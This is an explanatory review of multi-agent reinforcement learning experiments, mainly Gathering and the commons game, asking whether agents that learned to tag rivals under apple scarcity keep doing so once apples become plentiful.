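# Does aggression learned under scarcity persist in multi-agent reinforcement learning games?

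## The games, the agents and the question

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at once, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers build small video games as environments to study when self-interested agents fight and when they leave each other alone.

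In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents at the AI company DeepMind learned to collect apples side by side when there were enough, and to shoot each other when apples were scarce. The question is whether two agents that have learned to shoot each other over scarce apples stop when apples become plentiful.

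A trained agent of this kind acts on numbers set by earlier rewards, so it may keep shooting after scarcity ends and the reason for shooting has gone. Whether it does depends on how it learned, what it can observe and what its rival is doing. No published study seems to have trained agents under lasting scarcity, ended the scarcity and then counted how often they still attacked, so any answer has to draw on experiments with related aims.

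### Gathering and the commons game

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the rules of Gathering. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. The apple then disappears and returns after a fixed number of steps, the respawn time N_apple, which the experimenters set long to make apples scarce or short to make them abundant. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the rival, removing it from the game for N_tagged steps. Tagging itself does not change either agent's reward, so competition over the apples is the only possible motive for it.

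At each step an agent picks one of eight actions: step forward, back, left or right, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. An episode, one complete round of play, lasts 1,000 steps. The agent sees only a small colour image of the squares around it, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, in which it appears blue and its rival red. The image doesn't show the respawn time, so the agent can respond to scarcity only through its visible effects, mainly the number of green apple pixels.

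Leibo and colleagues measure aggression by the beam-use rate, which is the number of times an agent fires divided by the time both agents are in play. The division matters because an agent on its own has no one to shoot. The rate counts every shot equally, whether or not it hits or is aimed at the rival. It does not imply anger, and Leibo and colleagues point out that their agents have no internal variables that directly match the factors, such as trust and emotion, that social psychologists use to explain human cooperation.

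*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduces the commons game, built to study a shared resource that overuse can destroy. Several of its experiments use twelve agents. Apples regrow faster where more apples remain. At each step, an empty spot has a 1 per cent chance of growing an apple if one or two apples lie within two squares, 5 per cent if three or four do, and 10 per cent if more do. With no apples nearby the chance is zero, so once agents have stripped an area bare, nothing grows there until the episode ends. The agents have the same kinds of action as in Gathering, but here one hit is enough to remove an agent, which stays out for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit brings no direct reward or penalty. The tagged agent cannot pick apples while it is out, and the shooter gives up the apples it could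 have picked instead of chasing and aiming.

Scarcity therefore means something different in each game. In Gathering the experimenters set it directly, while in the commons game the agents largely produce it themselves by picking apples faster than they regrow. The measures also differ. Perolat and colleagues track a "peace" metric, the average number of agents in play rather than in time-out, so a shot that misses does not change it.

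### How the agents learn

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's expected total reward, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The agents in both games also use a γ of 0.99 by default.

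What these agents learn is a set of action values, also known as Q-values. An action value is the total discounted reward that an agent expects if it takes a given action in a given situation and carries on from there. With a value for every action, choosing is easy: take the action with the largest one. Q-learning, the method behind both games, begins with arbitrary values and corrects them from experience:

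Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this equation, s is the situation, a the action, r the reward that followed, s′ the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) the value of the best action available there. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had predicted. The learning rate α is the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update.

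The term γ max Q(s′, a′) spreads value backwards from a reward to the actions that lead to it. A small example in *Reinforcement Learning* has three squares in a column and a reward of 1 for leaving at the bottom, with γ at 0.9 and α at 1. After the first episode, only the last step down has a value, which is 1. The step before it gets a value of 0.9 in the second episode, and the step before that gets 0.81 in the third. Firing a beam can gain value in the same way, although it earns no reward itself. A tag removes the rival, so the remaining agent can collect apples without competition. Its actions then have high values, and the update passes a discounted share of that value back to the shot.

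An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose apples are so scarce that each of two agents gets one every ten steps, while an agent alone would get one every five. An attack takes five steps of aiming, during which the attacker picks nothing, and then removes the rival for 25 steps. With γ at 0.99, the attacker loses about 0.5 apples and gains about 2.1, a net gain of 1.6. With γ at 0.9, the net gain falls to about 0.14, because most of the gain comes late. If apples instead return so fast that an agent picks one every two steps whether or not the rival is there, the attacker loses almost 2.5 apples and gains nothing.

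An agent that redid this calculation would stop firing as soon as it knew that apples had become plentiful. The agents in Gathering don't do this calculation. Their values are stored in a neural network of a type that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced for video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A table with one entry per situation is impractical when the situations are images, so they trained a network, the deep Q-network or DQN, to take screen pixels as input and output a value for each possible action. It learned from random samples of a large store of past steps, not just the latest step. In Gathering and the commons game, each agent has its own small DQN and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The store in Gathering holds 100,000 steps by default, equal to a hundred episodes, and new steps gradually replace old ones.

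During training the agents also explore by acting at random, with some probability, instead of using their values. In both games this probability falls from 1 to 0.1 and stays there. One action in eight is the beam, so at 0.1 random choice alone produces 0.0125 shots per step, or about twelve in an episode if both agents stay in play throughout. An agent that has otherwise stopped attacking but still explores at this rate will therefore have a beam-use rate near 0.0125 rather than zero.

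Q-learning is model-free. A model-free agent learns the values of actions directly from the rewards that follow them, without representing how its environment works. These values summarize past experience, and only further experience changes them. A model-based agent learns a representation of which situations follow from which actions and where the rewards lie. It uses this representation to predict the consequences of each action before choosing, so correcting the representation changes its choices at once.

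Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, illustrate the difference with the route home from work. A driver who hears that a road is blocked can plan another way immediately, but stored values change only after the driver has run into the block. Each stored value is a single total. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, named this kind of storage "caching" and stressed that a cached value has lost its connection to the particular outcomes behind it. The value of firing in Gathering reflects the apples that earlier tags made available, but it does not record that apples were scarce at the time. Leibo and colleagues accept this limitation and present their agents as a model of cooperation by habit rather than deliberation.

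### Greed and fear

How the two agents affect each other is a matter for game theory, which describes a conflict of this kind with four payoffs. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when

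- R > P
- R > S
- 2R > T + S
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

Mutual cooperation is then better than mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, or taking turns exploiting one another. The last line gives the two motives to defect anyway, greed and fear. Greed (T > R) means that a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. Fear (P > S) means that a player does better by defecting against a defector than by cooperating. Three standard games combine these motives differently.

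| Game | R | P | S | T | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | fear |

Leibo and colleagues classified whole policies as cooperative or defecting, because players in Gathering never make a single choice between the two. They took the cooperators from training runs with abundant apples and short removal times, where policies fired little, and the defectors from runs with scarce apples and long removal times. They then had sampled pairs of policies play each other and averaged the rewards to estimate R, P, S and T. A game over many steps is a sequential social dilemma if these estimated payoffs satisfy the inequalities, meaning that selfish policies benefit the individual but leave everyone worse off than cooperative ones would.

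When Gathering was a dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed is the temptation to remove the rival and collect every apple. The fear is that an agent that never shoots back at an aggressive rival will get no time alone with the apples. When both agents shoot, they tend to alternate in tagging each other, so each gets some time alone.

### Why attacks might outlast scarcity

An agent trained under scarcity may stop attacking when apples become plentiful. If it learned to fire its beam only when few apples are in view, it will fire less often without any further learning. This is state-contingent aggression, which means the agent attacks only in situations where attacking increases its reward. It requires that the agent sometimes encountered plentiful apples nearby during training, or that its network generalizes well from few apples to many. If the agent keeps attacking, there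 are at least four possible explanations.

Attacking may still increase an agent's reward for some other reason. In the commons game, Perolat and colleagues found that a tagged agent can't harvest for 25 steps, which gives the apples time to regrow, so tagging can help keep apples plentiful. An agent that keeps attacking for such a reason has adapted to the new conditions, and would have learned to attack in them even if it had never trained under scarcity. The natural comparison is therefore with agents that trained in abundance from the start.

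Carry-over is a failure of a policy that has finished training. Experimenters often fix a network's weights after training and then observe its behavior, and the fixed policy may respond to new conditions as it did to the old ones. One cause is that different conditions can look alike. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an image of a door, which could belong to many places in a building, each calling for a different action. Likewise, an image with a rival ahead and two apples beside it could come from a world where the missing apples will soon return or from one where they will be gone for a long time. Leibo and colleagues define the policy as a function of the current observation, so the same image produces the same values in both worlds. The opposite problem is that a screen crowded with apples may resemble nothing in the agent's training, in which case no past reward has determined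 what the network should output. More time in the new conditions does not help in either case, because the agent is no longer learning.

Slow unlearning can occur only if training continues. Experience of abundance lowers the agent's estimated value of firing, but each update closes only part of the gap, and for a while the store of past steps still contains many from the time of scarcity. The agent keeps firing until the estimated value of firing drops below that of the best alternative. These attacks are temporary by definition, but it is an open question whether they last a few episodes or most of a training run.

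Conflict can sustain itself without any agent making a mistake if each is better off attacking as long as the others attack. Abundance might create this situation by removing greed (T > R) but leaving fear (P > S). If apples are so plentiful that an agent picks them no faster alone than with company, T no longer exceeds R. But a tagged agent still loses the apples it would have picked while removed, and it loses more of them when apples are plentiful. If shooting back gives some protection against that, P stays above S. The payoffs would then form a Stag Hunt, in which two peaceful agents have no reason to start shooting and two shooting agents have no reason to stop first. This argument relies only on the game's rules, and only measured payoffs can settle whether Gathering takes this form under abundance.

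The explanations can also combine. If one agent is slow to unlearn firing, its rival has good reason to keep firing, and the rival's shots give the slow agent new experience in which firing back increases its reward. The beam-use rate, if measured only once soon after apples become plentiful, could be equally high in all of these cases.

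## Experiments that vary scarcity between training runs

The evidence that scarcity leads agents to attack comes from comparing separate training runs. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents in versions of Gathering where apples returned slowly and others in versions where apples returned quickly, keeping the rate fixed within each run. This design shows what agents learn at each level of scarcity, but not how an agent from a scarce run behaves once apples become plentiful. They seem to have put agents in that position for another purpose, but they did not report how often those agents fired.

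### Scarcity and removal time

Each agent learned with a small deep Q-network: two hidden layers of 32 units each, and eight outputs, one per action. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. Leibo and colleagues repeated this over a grid of respawn times (N_apple) and removal times (N_tagged) and compared the resulting beam-use rates. Agents fired often when apples were scarce and a tag removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. The rates appear only in a figure, and the text gives no numbers, so it supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size.

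Leibo and colleagues are less clear about games that pair scarce apples with short removals, or plentiful apples with long ones. In the main text, they describe policies as highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and as less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. Both descriptions fit these mixed cases. They are more definite in the figure caption, where they attribute aggression to the combination of scarcity and long removals.

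A simple calculation also favours the combination. Suppose an agent picks c apples per step while its rival is present and h apples per step while alone. An attack takes m steps of aiming, during which the agent picks nothing, and then removes the rival for N steps. The attack changes the agent's discounted reward by

(h − c)(γ^m + … + γ^(m+N−1)) − c(1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1))

The first part is the extra apples the agent picks while alone, and the second is the apples it gives up while aiming. The table applies this to three invented levels of supply, with γ at 0.99 and five steps of aiming. The scarce case with a 25-step removal is the example from the previous section.

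| Supply | Apples per step with rival (c) | Apples per step alone (h) | Net gain, 5-step removal | Net gain, 10-step removal | Net gain, 25-step removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Middling | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plentiful | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Removing a rival for five steps gains the attacker nothing, even when apples are scarce, because aiming takes as long as the removal lasts. When the removal lasts 25 steps, attacking produces a net gain at the medium apple supply too. The calculation omits the rival's shots, so it covers only the greed motive for attacking.

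### Changes to the agents

Leibo and colleagues also varied three properties of the agents and measured beam use again at different levels of scarcity.

The first was the discount factor. Agents with a larger discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, attacked more readily. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the delay between attacking and collecting the extra apples, which arrive only after the rival has gone.

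When apples were very plentiful, even agents with a large discount factor did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues call these games "paradisiacal". Apples return faster than one agent can pick them, so an agent collects as many with another agent present as it would alone. In the formula above, h then equals c, which makes the term for extra apples zero at every discount factor. An attacker therefore gains no apples and always loses the reward it gives up while aiming.

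This result is the best evidence that plentiful apples remove the motive to start a fight. But both agents in these runs had learned in abundance from the start, and neither faced a rival that already attacked. Such a rival could give an agent a reason to fire back even when apples are plentiful.

Leibo and colleagues next compared agents that stored 100,000 past steps with agents that stored a million, and found that those with the larger store attacked less. They suggest that a larger store gives an agent more experience of its rival's behavior, which helps more with dodging than with aiming. Shots would then miss more often, making firing less worthwhile.

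The larger store could also reduce attacks by making agents learn from outdated experience. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that when several agents learn at once, stored experience may no longer reflect how the others now behave. A store of a million steps covers a thousand episodes instead of a hundred, so more of its contents may come from earlier in training, when agents aimed badly and shots gained little. The agents might then attack less whether or not they dodge better. Leibo and colleagues do not report how often shots hit, which would help to separate the two explanations. If outdated experience is the cause, a larger store could also delay the opposite change, from attacking to not attacking.

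The last comparison was between two sizes of network, and agents with the larger one attacked more. Leibo and colleagues argue that attacking is harder to learn than collecting apples, because an agent has to aim at a moving rival but can collect apples while almost ignoring the rival. A larger network can represent the more complicated behavior.

The second game, Wolfpack, supports this explanation. Two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it, so cooperation is the behavior that requires coordination. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game, so larger networks do not make agents more aggressive in general.

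In a summary for DeepMind's website, Leibo and colleagues plot beam use against scarcity for two network sizes. Beam use rises with scarcity for both, so the effect is not limited to one network size. The larger network uses the beam more at every level of scarcity plotted. This difference is harder to interpret where apples are most plentiful, because the greed explanation predicts that both networks will stop attacking once there are enough apples. The plotted range may end before that point, or the larger network may fire the beam for some other reason.

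The difficulty of aiming also affects what counts as a fair comparison after scarcity ends. An agent trained in abundance may fire little both because it has no motive and because it never learned to aim. An agent trained under scarcity has already learned, so each attack takes less time. At the middling supply in the table, with a ten-step removal, an attack that takes five steps of aiming loses about 0.5 apples, but one that takes two steps gains about 0.3. The skilled agent would therefore keep attacking where an unskilled agent would have no reason to start. Its stored values would be correct, so further learning would not reduce them. This possibility follows from the arithmetic, but no experiment seems to have tested it. It does not arise in the most plentiful games, where even a perfectly aimed attack gains nothing.

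### Persistence while conditions stay the same

Leibo and colleagues remark that differences in beam use between environments appear early in training and "mostly persist throughout", and that when learning does change the rate, it almost always increases it. The supply of apples never changes within these runs, so the remark isn't evidence that aggression outlasts scarcity. An agent in a scarce run may keep firing simply because apples are still scarce and firing still increases its reward. Its record would look the same even if it would stop as soon as apples became plentiful.

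The tendency of aggression to increase during training does not show that it is irreversible either. Under constant scarcity, agents should aim better with practice, which makes each shot more valuable, and nothing in the environment gives them a reason to fire less. Aggression also does not always increase in related games. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) covers Harvest, another apple-collecting game, with apples regrowing at the default rate and agents that have preferences about their neighbours in a network. The agents with the most connections became less aggressive during training, although they remained more aggressive than the rest. Because agents in Gathering are purely self-interested and have no such preferences, the result shows only that aggression can decline during training without a change in apple regrowth.

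Random exploration also complicates the statement that changes are almost always increases. Agents in Gathering begin by choosing among all eight actions at random, so they fire on 12.5 per cent of steps. Once only 10 per cent of actions are random, random shots take up 1.25 per cent of steps. If the measured rate includes random shots, a peaceful agent's rate must fall by a factor of ten over training, which is hard to reconcile with the statement. Leibo and colleagues may have measured the agents without random actions, or they may not have counted this fall as a result of learning, but they do not say which.

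The difference matters most when aggression is low. If f is the share of steps on which the agent's action values favour firing, and random actions make up a tenth of its behavior, then

beam-use rate = 0.9f + 0.0125

Measured rates of 0.02 and 0.04 correspond to values of f of about 0.008 and 0.031, so a twofold difference in the measured rate reflects a nearly fourfold difference in f. Random shots are equally common in every condition, so they cannot explain why agents fire more under scarcity.

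The floor of 0.0125 may also vary with how much time the agents spend in play together. Leibo and colleagues do not say whether they count shots that an agent fires while its rival is out of play. Suppose they do, and an agent that fires only at random stays in play for all 1,000 steps while its rival is out for half of them. The agent fires about 12.5 shots, and dividing by the 500 steps with both agents in play gives a rate of 0.025, twice the usual floor. More frequent tagging would then raise the measured rate even if agents were no more inclined to fire. Counting only shots fired while both agents are in play would avoid this.

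### Scarcity-trained agents in plentiful games

The payoff analysis by Leibo and colleagues comes closest to testing agents after scarcity ends. They took peaceful policies trained with plentiful apples and aggressive policies trained with scarce apples, and had them play each other in every pairing. They repeated episodes until the average rewards settled, and used those averages to estimate the payoffs R, P, S and T.

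According to the description of the method, this produced estimates of all four payoffs "for the game corresponding to each abundance / conflict-cost" level tested. This wording most naturally suggests that the same two groups of policies played at every setting of the grid, but the diagram of the procedure doesn't confirm it, since it shows the conditions in which the policies trained and not those in which they later met. If so, agents that had learned to attack under scarcity also played in games with plentiful apples. That would test carry-over, since a policy with fixed weights would be facing conditions different from those it trained in.

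The published results do not show whether the agents kept firing, because Leibo and colleagues report payoffs for these matches rather than beam-use rates. They plot each game by its greed (T − R) and its fear (P − S). Some games did not qualify as social dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation was no better than mutual defection or because neither greed nor fear was present. They do not specify which respawn times produced those games.

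R − P in the plentiful games would be the most useful difference for this question, but it is not plotted. If two scarcity-trained agents stopped attacking when apples were plentiful, they should collect about as many apples as two peaceful agents, so P should be close to R. If they kept attacking, removals would reduce the number of apples they collect, so P should be lower.

A low P would still not prove that the agents kept attacking. Suppose an agent can pick an apple every two steps, or 500 in an episode. If it is tagged and removed ten times for 25 steps each, it loses 125 apples and ends with 375. An agent that is never tagged but takes a third longer to collect each apple also ends with 375. Training under scarcity could plausibly produce this slower agent, for instance by teaching it to wait beside an empty spot for an apple to return. Only a count of shots or tags could distinguish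 the two cases. Recording that count during the matches would have taken little extra work, because the agents were already trained and playing.

The policies in these matches had also often not trained together, and unfamiliar rivals might change the payoffs by themselves. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) provides a partial check. Its experiments repeated the same training with different random numbers, then matched agents from different runs. In one version of Gathering, average reward was 147.34 for agents that had trained together and 146.89 for agents that had trained apart, a difference of only 0.3 per cent. In a version of another game, Laser Tag, the average fell by about a third, from 30.44 to 20.03. The paper's explanation is that Gathering presumably requires no coordination, which fits agents that mostly collect apples and ignore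 each other. Agents that have learned to aim at one particular rival might be more sensitive to a change of opponent.

### Later work on Gathering

No published study through 2026 seems to have repeated the original grid of respawn and removal times. The finding that scarcity increases beam use in Gathering therefore rests on the original experiments. Leibo and colleagues do not report how many training runs each average includes or how much the runs varied. The same pattern appeared at two network sizes, which makes the finding somewhat more credible, but both results come from the same group and the same kind of learning algorithm.

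The experiment could be repeated using HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, an open-source environment modelled on Gathering. It includes all the maps from the original paper and code that retrains an agent in a couple of minutes. In its demonstration, a trained agent plays against one that acts at random. Training two agents together, as in the original experiment, would require further work.

Researchers who needed both cooperative and aggressive agents have often produced them without varying scarcity. Wang and colleagues cite the scarcity effect and consider using it, but they object that it requires thorough knowledge of the environment and the ability to modify the game. Instead, they give each agent its own reward plus a share of its rival's, ranging from zero for a selfish agent to one for a fully cooperative agent. At a share of one, an agent that removes its rival also loses the reward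 from the apples the rival would have picked, so the motive to attack can disappear even if apples stay scarce.

*SocialJax* (2025), a collection of social-dilemma games for testing learning algorithms, follows a similar approach. It gets cooperative policies by training agents on a common reward and defecting policies by training them on separate rewards. Such methods can measure the payoffs of a social dilemma without training agents under scarcity, so they provide no evidence on whether aggression learned under scarcity persists.

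Researchers have also moved towards other games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls Commons Harvest and Clean Up standard benchmarks. In Commons Harvest, as in the commons game, apples regrow faster when more of them remain. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. In both games the supply of apples depends on what the agents do, so experimenters cannot compare fixed levels of scarcity as directly as they can in Gathering.

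*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses Gathering but keeps scarcity constant. Gallego asked two large language models to write programs that play the game. Ten agents ran the same program, apples returned after 25 steps, and a tag removed an agent for 25 steps. After each attempt, the language model received the average reward, and in some runs also measures such as equality and peace, then revised its program.

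With the extra measures, the language models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and did not attack. Some of the programs written with reward alone included elaborate combat systems. Yet rewards in Gathering were nearly equal under the two kinds of feedback, at 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step across all agents for one language model and 3.47 and 3.53 for the other. Very different behavior can therefore produce similar totals, which is another reason not to infer aggression from payoffs.

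Gallego's experiment does not test the scarcity effect, and its agents have a different incentive from the Q-learning agents in Gathering. All ten of Gallego's agents run the same program, and the language model's task is to raise their average reward, so an attack that only transfers apples from one agent to another does not help. Each Q-learning agent learns only from its own reward, so it benefits if an attack transfers another agent's apples to it.

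Some studies that appear to repeat Gathering use a different game with the same name. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name for a version of the commons game. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating large numbers of agents, has a Gathering game in which agents can eat food or kill each other. Trained agents rush to the food first, but try to kill each other when two come close. This shows conflict over limited food, but there is no comparison in which food is plentiful.

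*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) offers a looser parallel, comparing two levels of competition in Survivor, a game in which agents eat food and can attack one another. With 230 agents, most ate peacefully and survived. With 630, those near the food rushed to eat it, while those further away formed groups and killed others. The suggested interpretation is that agents attack when they cannot see food and eat when they can, which would be state-contingent aggression. But an agent in Survivor earns a reward of 1 for attacking as part of a group, whereas a tag in Gathering earns nothing. Agents far from the food may attack because that is the best reward within reach, so their behavior does not show that they learned to attack to get more food for themselves.

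## An experiment in which scarcity comes and goes during training

The Gathering experiments kept the supply of apples constant within each training run. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, apples became scarce and then plentiful again while the same twelve agents kept learning. The agents began tagging each other when apples were scarce, and tagged each other more often as the apples came back. This seems to be the closest published case of attacks continuing after the scarcity in which they began. The result is hard to interpret because the tagging probably caused the apples to come back.

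### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues used four measures of the group's behavior. Efficiency is the number of apples all the agents together collect per step. Equality is 1 when every agent collects the same number, and lower when a few agents collect most of them. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500, and a lower value means the agents stripped the map early. Peace is the average number of agents in play. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps and lowers peace by 0.025, so a value of 10 among twelve agents would mean 80 hits in an episode.

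For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed dense. Efficiency was close to its peak, even though the agents started out moving at random. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches. They found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped, and peace rose steadily.

So plentiful apples can stop agents from firing at random, at least if the agents have never had a reason to fire. Part of the rise in peace would have happened without any learning, because random shots become rarer as exploration falls to its final level. Perolat and colleagues don't state how many episodes that takes. The rise still suggests that the agents had not learned to value firing the beam above other actions, because if they had, they would have kept firing by choice as random shots became rarer.

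After about episode 900, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they picked apples faster than the apples could regrow, and the supply collapsed in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when acting at random. In a recording made after 1,100 episodes of training, no apples are left after about 500 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, since any apple it left was still there for it to pick later. With eleven other agents around, another agent is likely to take that apple first.

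The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents discovered that when apples were very scarce, they could tag a rival and collect the apples that rival would have taken. They then learned to tag "in situations of greater and greater abundance". Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually slightly exceeding their original levels. In a recording made after 3,900 episodes, the apples last for the whole episode.

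Perolat and colleagues do not plot tagging against the number of apples in view, so they provide no count to support the quoted description. Their curves are consistent with it, however. If the agents had tagged only when apples were scarce, peace should have risen as the apples returned, but it fell. Some of the tagging may still have happened in bare patches, which can exist even when the map has many apples overall.

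It is also unclear how regular the pattern was. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) asked, in comments published with the paper, how many runs the curves average and what their shading means. The published caption includes neither detail.

### Why the tagging continued

The agents never stopped learning, so carry-over in the strict sense cannot explain the later tagging. Slow unlearning doesn't fit well either. If tagging had lost its value once apples returned, it should have gradually become rarer, but peace kept falling, and the agents were still tagging in the recording made about 2,400 episodes after the recovery began.

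A simpler possibility is that tagging still increased an agent's reward. In Gathering, an agent gains nothing by attacking once apples return faster than one agent can pick them. In the commons game, future growth depends on how many apples are left, so a rival can do lasting damage to a rich patch. The table shows this effect, calculated from the regrowth rule on the assumption that the number of apples near an empty spot stays the same.

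| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait | Chance of regrowth within 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps | 22% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps | 72% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps | 93% |

A rival that picks a few apples from a dense patch can therefore halve the patch's regrowth, and one that nearly strips the patch can cut regrowth to a tenth. Tagging such a rival protects later harvests even if apples are plentiful when the agent fires.

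The same argument doesn't apply to the first 900 episodes, when agents gave up tagging, because their rivals were then poor harvesters and the supply was in no danger. By the third phase, each agent shared the map with eleven skilled harvesters. The same number of apples could thus call for different actions, depending on how quickly the other agents could empty the map. The agents' aim had probably also improved, so each attack would take fewer shots. An agent could have good reason to fire when apples were plentiful at episode 3,900 but not at episode 500, even if it kept no habit from the scarcity in between.

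Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to tagging, because it left fewer agents harvesting at once. They support this with a run in which they disabled tagging. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

That explains why the apples returned, but not why any individual agent tagged. Every agent in play benefits from having one fewer harvester, but only the tagger spends time chasing and aiming. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, describe the general difficulty as the "second-order free rider problem", in which each member of a group would prefer that others do the work of protecting a shared resource. Agents that learn only from their own rewards need a private gain from tagging.

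Perolat and colleagues estimated the payoffs to agents that tag and agents that don't, in groups with different numbers of each. After 500 episodes, both kinds did worse whenever one more of the other agents switched from tagging to not tagging, which suggests that tagging already benefited the rest of the group. Agents in the main run were giving up tagging at that stage, so the benefit to others evidently wasn't enough to sustain it.

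After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mix of the two, so tagging was the better choice for each agent whatever the others did. Yet the group's average reward was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, though the NIPS reviewer thought that six non-taggers looked slightly better in the plot. Either way, a group of twelve taggers would have collected more apples if about half had stopped tagging. Private gain can explain why more than about half the agents would tag, but protecting the common supply cannot.

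However, these payoffs are totals for whole episodes, and an episode can contain both scarce and plentiful moments. A policy that tags in both could earn more than one that never tags, even if tagging during the plentiful moments was wasted. An appendix also describes the two groups as players with and without the ability to tag, so the comparison may reflect the value of having the beam at all.

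For this reason, the results do not rule out that tagging spread from scarce situations to plentiful ones through the network. An agent's network gives similar values to similar images, so learning to fire with three apples in view could raise the value of firing with six. Such spreading would lead agents to tag first under great scarcity and then under less and less of it, as they did, but so would discovering one situation after another in which tagging increased their reward. Spreading could well explain why agents tried the beam again when apples were plentiful, after having abandoned it. It would explain why they kept using it there for thousands of episodes only if the shots were also useful, or lost them so little reward that learning hardly acted against firing.

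### One agent with a beam

Each agent might also have kept firing because the others did. When all twelve can tag, this is hard to separate from the other explanations, because each agent's shots change what its rivals gain from firing. Perolat and colleagues ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents could tag. The other agents could not tag it back, so the threat of being tagged cannot explain its behavior.

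The agent still learned to tag. It took over part of the map and used the beam to keep the others out. Across runs with different random seeds, the tagging agents stayed within a smaller area than the non-tagging agents and collected more apples. The other eleven agents generally exhausted the apples in the rest of the map, while the tagger usually kept a healthy supply inside its territory.

This is the paper's best evidence that tagging can benefit an agent even when apples are plentiful. The tagger had a good supply around it and still gained by excluding others, because they would have stripped its patch as they had stripped the rest. With the others excluded, the tagger can later pick the apples it leaves, which is also why the lone agent harvests with restraint.

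The result does not rule out that self-defence may have added to the tagging when all twelve agents could tag, and the payoff estimates would not show how much. The single tagger also still faced scarcity around it, because its rich patch was surrounded by rivals that had little food and nowhere better to go. Perolat and colleagues report its reward and the size of its range, but not how often it fired or whether it had learned to fire before its patch recovered.

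Experiments with walled maps give some further support to the idea of private gain, although these results are also rewards and not counts of tags. On these maps all twelve agents could tag, and the apples grew in four regions. Rewards were more unequal when each region had a single entrance than when there were several entrances or no inner walls. An agent that learned early to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared on the map with four equal regions, but the other agents never caught up on a map where one region had more closely spaced apples, which regrow faster.

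### Later versions of the game

The recovery has not appeared reliably in later work. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) describes the three phases as background, then trains ten agents in Harvest, a similar game where agents can also remove each other with a beam. In ten runs without added incentives, the average number of apples per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to roughly 50, while average sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Wu reports no recovery, although training lasted more than 5,000 episodes.

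The collapse was also milder, at about a quarter of the peak, compared with more than half of the starting level in the original. Agents in Wu's version may find it harder to spot intruders and guard a patch because they see only five squares in each direction, whereas the original agents see 20 squares ahead. Whatever the cause, agents with a beam do not always end up protecting the supply.

In a small project for the AI Safety Camp research programme, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski rebuilt the commons game with ten agents and compared runs with and without tagging. They report that adding tagging raised total rewards but lowered sustainability. The sustainability result contradicts Perolat and colleagues, but "adding tagging" could refer to either the beam itself or a penalty for tagging in the reputation system they were testing. They also seem to have run each condition only once,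 so this result alone is weak evidence against Perolat and colleagues.

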